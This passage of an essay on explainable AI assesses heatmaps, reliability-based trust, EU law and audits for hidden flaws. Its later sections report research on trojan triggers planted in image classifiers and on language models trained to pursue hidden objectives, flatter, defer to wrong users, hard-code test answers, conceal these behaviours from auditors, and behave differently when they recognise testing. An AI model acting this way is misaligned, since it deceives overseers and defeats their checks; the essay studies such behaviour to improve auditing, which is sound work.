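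Making answers easier to check also has limits as a remedy. A doctor can't confirm from a scan that a tumour will return within five years, and a loan officer can't confirm that an applicant will repay. In such cases, an explanation can at most point to a fact the person can check, such as a misread income. An explanation also adds little when the answer is easy to check without one, as with the easy mazes.

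Someone who uses an explanation to check an answer has a good reason to rely on that answer, but this isn't yet trust in the model, and a person who checks every answer hardly needs to trust it. Trust can develop if the person keeps track of how often the answers pass the check. The model's record would then warrant that trust, and the explanations would have contributed by making the record easier to collect.

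### Reliability instead of explanation

Some researchers in medicine conclude that doctors should rely on a model's track record and do without explanations of individual outputs. The best-known statement of this view is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), in which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may mark part of a lung, for example, without indicating whether the model responded to the texture of the tissue, the shape of the heart's border or an artefact of the scanner. The doctor has to decide which it was, and tends to assume that the model used the feature she would have looked for. The doctors in the experiment by Han and colleagues behaved in much this way, trusting well-placed heatmaps even when the faithfulness score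 was near zero.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing clinical models thoroughly on data from the developer and from other hospitals, and advise against requiring them to be explainable. But they accept that explanations can help developers examine how a model behaves overall. The ESMO panel took a similar position on cancer biomarkers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher London argues more generally that evidence of accuracy and benefit should count for more than an explanation of why something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Medicine has also adopted treatments that made sense in theory but proved useless or harmful in trials.

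In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base a similar view on computational reliabilism. This theory holds that people are justified in believing the results of a process that is usually right, even if they can't follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the software and its outputs, tests of how results change when the assumptions do, the record of similar systems, and expert knowledge. This is a case for what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor who is justified in believing a reliable result still has to decide with the patient what to do about it.

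The most serious objection to trusting a network because of its good test record is that its performance may not carry over to new hospitals. The COVID-19 networks failed in this way, and heatmaps revealed part of the reason. Defenders of this approach can answer that tests at new hospitals also revealed the failure, and measured its size. But a heatmap may reveal the problem earlier and suggest what kind of test to run. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of heatmaps by developers.

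The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Aspirin tablets have the same contents in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change with the scanner and the population. Regulators require drug trials that measure patient outcomes, but developers often test models only on stored images. London's argument therefore supports using models that have passed comparable trials, and monitoring them in use, more than it supports using models that score well on one dataset.

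Another reply is that a model which is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for this one, and the doctor needs a reason to suspect it. Doctors do need this, but the experiments give little reason to think that current explanations provide it. In the loan experiment, RSR fell when people had explanations, meaning that they became less likely to resist the errors they were there to catch. Accuracy figures for similar patients, or a well-calibrated probability, address the need more directly, though neither will reveal an error that the model makes with high confidence.

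Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* that neither an explanation of each output nor an accuracy score means much to doctors who don't know how the developer and the hospital tested the system, what they assumed and how they watch for failures. They want institutions to provide this information, which they call an institutional explanation. It gives doctors evidence about when to rely on the model, and it can be accurate even if nobody understands the network.

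A patient who was refused a treatment, or an applicant who was refused a loan, may want to know the grounds in order to contest them, even if the model is reliable. If the patient believes that the hospital entered the wrong age, the model's record of accuracy doesn't address that concern. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to explain a decision, but an explanation can serve that purpose without increasing anyone's trust in the model.

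### European law

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles prescribes a particular method, such as SHAP, or requires evidence that an explanation improves anyone's reliance. According to the National Law Review's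 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

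## What explanations can show about safety

Someone who hopes that explanations will help show whether a model is safe may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The model has a particular flaw, such as reading a hospital's label on an X-ray instead of the lungs.
2. The model is free of a known kind of flaw, such as reliance on text in the image.
3. The model has no serious flaw of any kind.

A single good experiment can establish that a flaw exists. If changing nothing but the label changes the diagnosis, the network uses the label. To conclude that a known kind of flaw is absent, an auditor needs a search that would probably have found it. Let p be the probability of the flaw before the search, and let s be the detection rate, the share of flawed models in which the search finds the flaw. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of the flaw after an unsuccessful search is

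p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular flaw. A search that finds nothing lowers this to 2.4% if its detection rate is 90%, but only to 14.9% if its detection rate is 30%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by deliberately building the flaw into some models. They can't do this for flaws that nobody has thought of, so these experiments can't show that a model has no serious flaws.

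### Two flaws that heatmaps helped to find

In the best-known success, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that name the objects in photographs. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that computes statistics of small patterns in the image and adds them up with learned weights. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older program. The famous flaw the paper found was in the older program, not the neural network.

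The network's heatmap from layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and its rider, while the older program's marked the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a notice. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without realizing this. The test images came from the same collection, so a program that relied on the notice got good test scores.

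Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Removing the notice from a photograph of a horse stopped the older program from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older program classified it as a horse. These edits are direct evidence that the program used the notice, and they would be equally good evidence whatever had prompted the researchers to test it.

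Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so the researchers also had a program group similar ones. It sorted the older program's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups: those highlighting horses with riders, those highlighting hurdles and other riding equipment, those highlighting the notice in upright pictures, and those highlighting it in wide pictures. Grouping also exposed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. The network needs square images, so they had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

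The COVID-19 networks, which did much worse at new hospitals, were studied more thoroughly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained them the same way as several published systems. Their 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific articles, and the more than 112,000 images of other patients came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained on a second dataset, with both groups from the same region of Spain, did just as poorly elsewhere. The researchers also tried simpler models, and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Neither change eliminated the drop in performance at new hospitals.

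To find out what the networks used, the researchers first drew heatmaps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters for left and right, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn images of healthy patients into images that looked like those of COVID-19 patients, and the reverse. This network changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed the letters and the borders.

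Finally, they swapped the letters between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of a patient without it. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the first image and rose by 13.85 in the second, multiplying the second image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the first image, and their p-value of 0.005 for the second implies that only four did on that image. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another image raised the log odds by 6.57.

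Explanations supplied only part of the evidence in the study by DeGrave and colleagues. The images from other hospitals revealed the failure, the heatmaps and altered images suggested causes, and the swaps confirmed two of them. The researchers nevertheless conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. They are right that a test at new hospitals can miss a shortcut, as in the earlier example of patient positioning. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as reliably at new hospitals as at the original ones.

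It is harder to show that a shortcut is absent, but researchers can do it for a named shortcut. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with "detectives", which are classifiers for one shortcut each, such as sharpness or contrast. They certified the detectives before the test. If a detective can distinguish positive from negative images better than chance, the collection contains the shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public collection, COVIDx, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is good evidence that a network trained on those three would not learn to rely on sharpness or contrast. The network could still rely on something for which there was no detective.

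### Watermarks in the wrong heatmaps

Heatmaps have no such certificate. How strongly a marked watermark suggests that the network uses it depends on how often heatmaps also mark watermarks that the network has no reason to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark, so it helped to tell the animals apart. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

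The table lists each network's AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

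The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since they did worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog. A useful heatmap should distinguish them from the networks in the middle row, which did equally well with any mixture of watermarks.

Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels under the watermark by the average over the whole image, using five attribution methods that included Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with one, whichever way they had trained the network. Whether the picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. An edge detector gave similar results.

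In another experiment, the researchers reversed the brightness encoding, so that bright pixels had low values instead of high ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were as accurate as before, but the version of SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is consistent with how methods that multiply by the pixel's value work, and it suggests that brightness strongly influenced the original result. A similar study with light and dark photographs of animals and vehicles also found that the explanations from most of the methods varied with the brightness of the test picture.

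These results raise doubts about the 2019 case, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a heatmap marks a watermark about as strongly for a network that doesn't rely on it as for one that does, the mark is only weak evidence of reliance. Clark and colleagues argue that the copyright notice may have stood out in the heatmap because it was conspicuous, and that it also happened to be a shortcut.

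Even if that is so, two points support the original finding. The edits with the horse and the car don't depend on heatmaps, so the older program certainly used the notice. And the neural network's heatmap for the same photograph did not mark the notice, although it was just as conspicuous. Conspicuousness alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the comparison isn't clean, because the two programs were of different kinds and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of the method for them.

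Clark and colleagues also somewhat overstate their case when they call the attributions "largely independent of the actual model". When they compared all three kinds of training instead of two, the training accounted for 8% to 31% of the variation, because the attributions gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Watermarks did affect those networks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs in the test had one, so a heatmap that marked the watermark was not simply wrong. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and standard settings, and they discarded the signs of the attributions, a choice that had made a large difference in the randomisation tests.

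The developer still needs to know whether the network has learned a shortcut that will fail in use. She can find out by testing it on pictures in which the watermark no longer indicates a dog, but not from an explanation that merely marks the watermark.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can at least test for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

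They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm without using any explanation that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the class with the signal. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

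The researchers then put different questions to the explanations, according to what the engineer has in hand:

- If she has images with the signal and knows what to look for, does the explanation of a spurious network single out the signal?
- If she has only images without the signal, do the explanations of a spurious network differ from those of a normal one?
- If the network is normal, does the explanation nevertheless make it look as if it relied on the signal?

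Attribution methods and TCAV, which measures the effect of a user-chosen concept, could detect a tag or stripes when the engineer knew about them. They were less effective for the blur, which has no outline to mark. Without images that contained the signal, none of the methods gave a reliable warning. Attribution methods also raised false alarms by marking the signal for normal networks. Clark and colleagues found consistent results four years later.

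An experiment with 200 people gave similar results. The participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heatmaps, others TCAV scores, others the training images that had most influenced the output, and others only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Without the warning, no kind of explanation helped people detect that the model relied on a spurious signal. With the warning, only TCAV did, and only when the signal was visible.

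*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations of flawed and flawless networks differ measurably, an engineer can use that difference only if she knows what the flawless network's explanations would look like. She usually has only one network and doesn't know whether it is flawed.

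A network can also have a flaw that hardly any available image would reveal. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier. A trojan is a response to a particular trigger that an attacker, or in this case a researcher, trains into a network by altering a small part of the training data. A patch with a smiling emoji made the network classify images as "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and an ordinary fork in the picture made it choose "cicada" 31% of the time. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example to the texture of jaguar fur. The researchers altered as few as one in 3,000 training images, and accuracy on ordinary test images dropped by only 2.9 percentage points.

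Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, which an auditor would not have. The methods only had to mark the trigger patch, but most struggled to do better than an edge detector. The researchers then tested methods that need no images with the trigger, because they construct an input that strongly produces a chosen output, such as "cicada". A person then tries to guess the trigger from the constructed input. These methods did better, although the researchers say they leave much room for improvement.

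Trojans are stronger and simpler than most accidental flaws, so an attribution method that can't locate them is unlikely to do well with subtler flaws. But a method that finds planted triggers may still miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues also note that interpretability tools of any kind had seldom found previously unknown bugs. The aeroplane padding is one of the few clear examples of such a discovery.

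### Audits of language models

A language model can have flaws of a different kind, such as a tendency to favour one country's interests or to flatter its users. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of researchers look for it without knowing what it was. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the result comes from one model and four teams, and the experiment can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

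*AuditBench* uses a language model in place of the teams, and has 56 target models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic or deferring to users even when they are wrong. Each behaviour has four versions. The researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The more effective method penalised confessions as well as showing the model good replies.

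The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed-length investigation, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any were right. Each condition included 16 audits of each target.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
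| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the target model's internals. In text completion, the target continues a raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the target's answer. The helper, another language model, writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the auditor often didn't use the tool or used it badly.

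On average, tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On targets with the more effective training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into words, helped little with any group of targets.

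Individual audits show how such a tool can help and how it can fail. One target was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. An auditor with only chat found this in one of 16 attempts, compared with eight when it had a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But with text completion or prefilling with a helper, the auditor succeeded in 15. Another target wrote programs that reproduced the expected answers to test cases instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use a tool's evidence the tool-to-agent gap. Steering models towards honesty also hindered the auditor, because it made them admit to faults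 they didn't have, which the auditor pursued instead of the real ones.

If the probability of a hidden behaviour is 20% before an audit, an unsuccessful audit with the best tool lowers it to 9.5%. For the hardest group of targets, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the probability falls only to 16.3%. These figures are optimistic because they assume no false alarms. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, since all 56 targets had a planted behaviour, but an auditor with ten guesses will usually have some wrong ones. Repeating the audit may not help much, since the same tool tends to miss the same behaviours. The auditor was a small model, and a more capable one might find more, but the researchers suggest that the advantage of having a helper may also shrink as auditors become more capable.

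The results for sparse autoencoders agree with negative results on practical tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes that read an autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of requests that were not in the training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. However, detecting harmful intent is a task with a known target, while the appeal of a list of features is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. *AuditBench* tests for that more directly, and the benefit there was also small.

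Developers also report evidence of this kind in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to that recognition, misbehaviour became more frequent in some cases. The result is useful because it comes from an intervention and bears on how far the behavioural tests can be trusted, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe. A system card can also report that a kind of explanation has become less useful, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did for the model's reasoning text.

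### From "no bad reason" to "safe"

Suppose that a hospital has looked through several hundred heatmaps, found nothing suspicious and concluded that its network is safe. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The heatmaps cover the inputs on which a serious flaw would operate.
2. If the network relied on a bad reason for one of these inputs, the heatmap would show it.
3. The person looking at the heatmap would recognise the reason as bad.
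4. A network without bad reasons is safe.

Heatmaps made for a random sample of inputs can miss the ones that trigger a rare flaw. If one image in 1,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 500 images has only a 39% chance of including one. Deliberately choosing unusual images improves the odds, but someone has to think of the right kind. For the networks with planted tags, heatmaps of images without tags gave no clear warning. Language models with a behaviour that appears only for certain users pose the same problem.

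In the experiments with watermarks, explanation methods did mark watermarks that the networks relied on, so the greater risk there is that a heatmap marks so much else that the watermark doesn't stand out. A heatmap may not show reliance on a blurred background in any recognisable form, because a mark on the whole background could mean that the network uses the blur, the scenery or the animal's outline. If developers have trained a network until its heatmaps look right, clean heatmaps are no evidence that it has stopped relying on a bad reason, since Dembinsky and colleagues found that such training changed the heatmaps more than the behaviour.

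People recognise a bad reason more easily when they expect it. In the dog breed experiment, participants who had not been warned did not benefit from the explanations. It took knowledge of radiology to see that shoulders were a bad reason for diagnosing COVID-19, and the auditor with the programming feature could see the clue on its screen. This premise is the easiest to improve, by giving auditors a list of known shortcuts, but the list would not include shortcuts nobody has found yet.

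Suppose that, if the sample contained the trigger, a heatmap would have an 80% chance of showing the flaw, and the reader would then have a 70% chance of recognising it. Since the sample has a 39% chance of containing the trigger, the hospital's search has a 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22%, chance of detecting the flaw. If the probability of the flaw was 20% before the search, it is still about 16% after several hundred clean heatmaps. These numbers are invented, but all are generous for a flaw that nobody suspects.

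A network can also be unsafe when it has good reasons for its outputs. It can use the right part of the lung and still be wrong too often on blurred scans. A language model can harm someone by answering a question about a poison accurately, from sound chemistry. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that learned to play a pinball video game by ignoring the flippers and nudging the table, which let it score without limit but would have ended the game on a real machine. Its heatmaps correctly marked the switches that gave the most points. Those switches were a good reason for its moves under the program's rules, but the rules were flawed because they allowed the nudging.

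The inference fails, but a better search would help with some of its premises, and mechanistic research aims to provide one. Barez and colleagues ask in their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think behavioural safety measures do not hold up well against failures such as deception, but that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient either. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the research, and the hospital would have this kind of false confidence.

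### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all of this and reply that they never meant to certify a network with heatmaps. On their view, an explanation suggests where to look, and other methods find out whether the suggestion is right. The copyright notice and the COVID-19 networks both fit this description. A careful version of the procedure has five steps:

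1. Look for a pattern in the explanations, such as frequent marks on the letters in an X-ray.
2. State what should happen if the network relies on it, for example that swapping the letters will change the diagnosis.
3. Make the change, and compare its effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the image.
4. Test the network on new data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.
5. After any repair, repeat the tests, not just the heatmaps.

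Swapping the letters in the third step shows that the network uses them, and the new data in the fourth step show how much its accuracy depends on them. A network may respond to a watermark and still do equally well without it. This was true of the networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and might make it worse.

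Used like this, an unfaithful heatmap does limited damage. If it marks a watermark that the network ignores, the swap has no effect and the developer has lost an hour. But a developer with a hundred false leads may never get to the real flaw. In *AuditBench*, the auditors that followed up false confessions did worse than those with no tool.

The defence therefore needs a comparison with other ways of getting ideas. Reading through the training images might also have revealed the copyright notice, as Lapuschkin and colleagues admit, although nobody seems to have done so for years. A list of shortcuts from earlier projects takes little effort to make and would have included text on X-rays, since researchers had already found a pneumonia network that used it. For language models, trying many varied prompts found more hidden behaviours than examining the models' internals. The evidence in favour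 of explanations is a few discoveries, like the padding around the aeroplanes, that no one was looking for and other methods had not turned up. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give some auditors explanations and others the same amount of time without them, then count the flaws each group confirms. *AuditBench* does this for artificial auditors and planted behaviours. Doing the same for people looking for accidental flaws in medical networks would be more useful than developing another attribution method.
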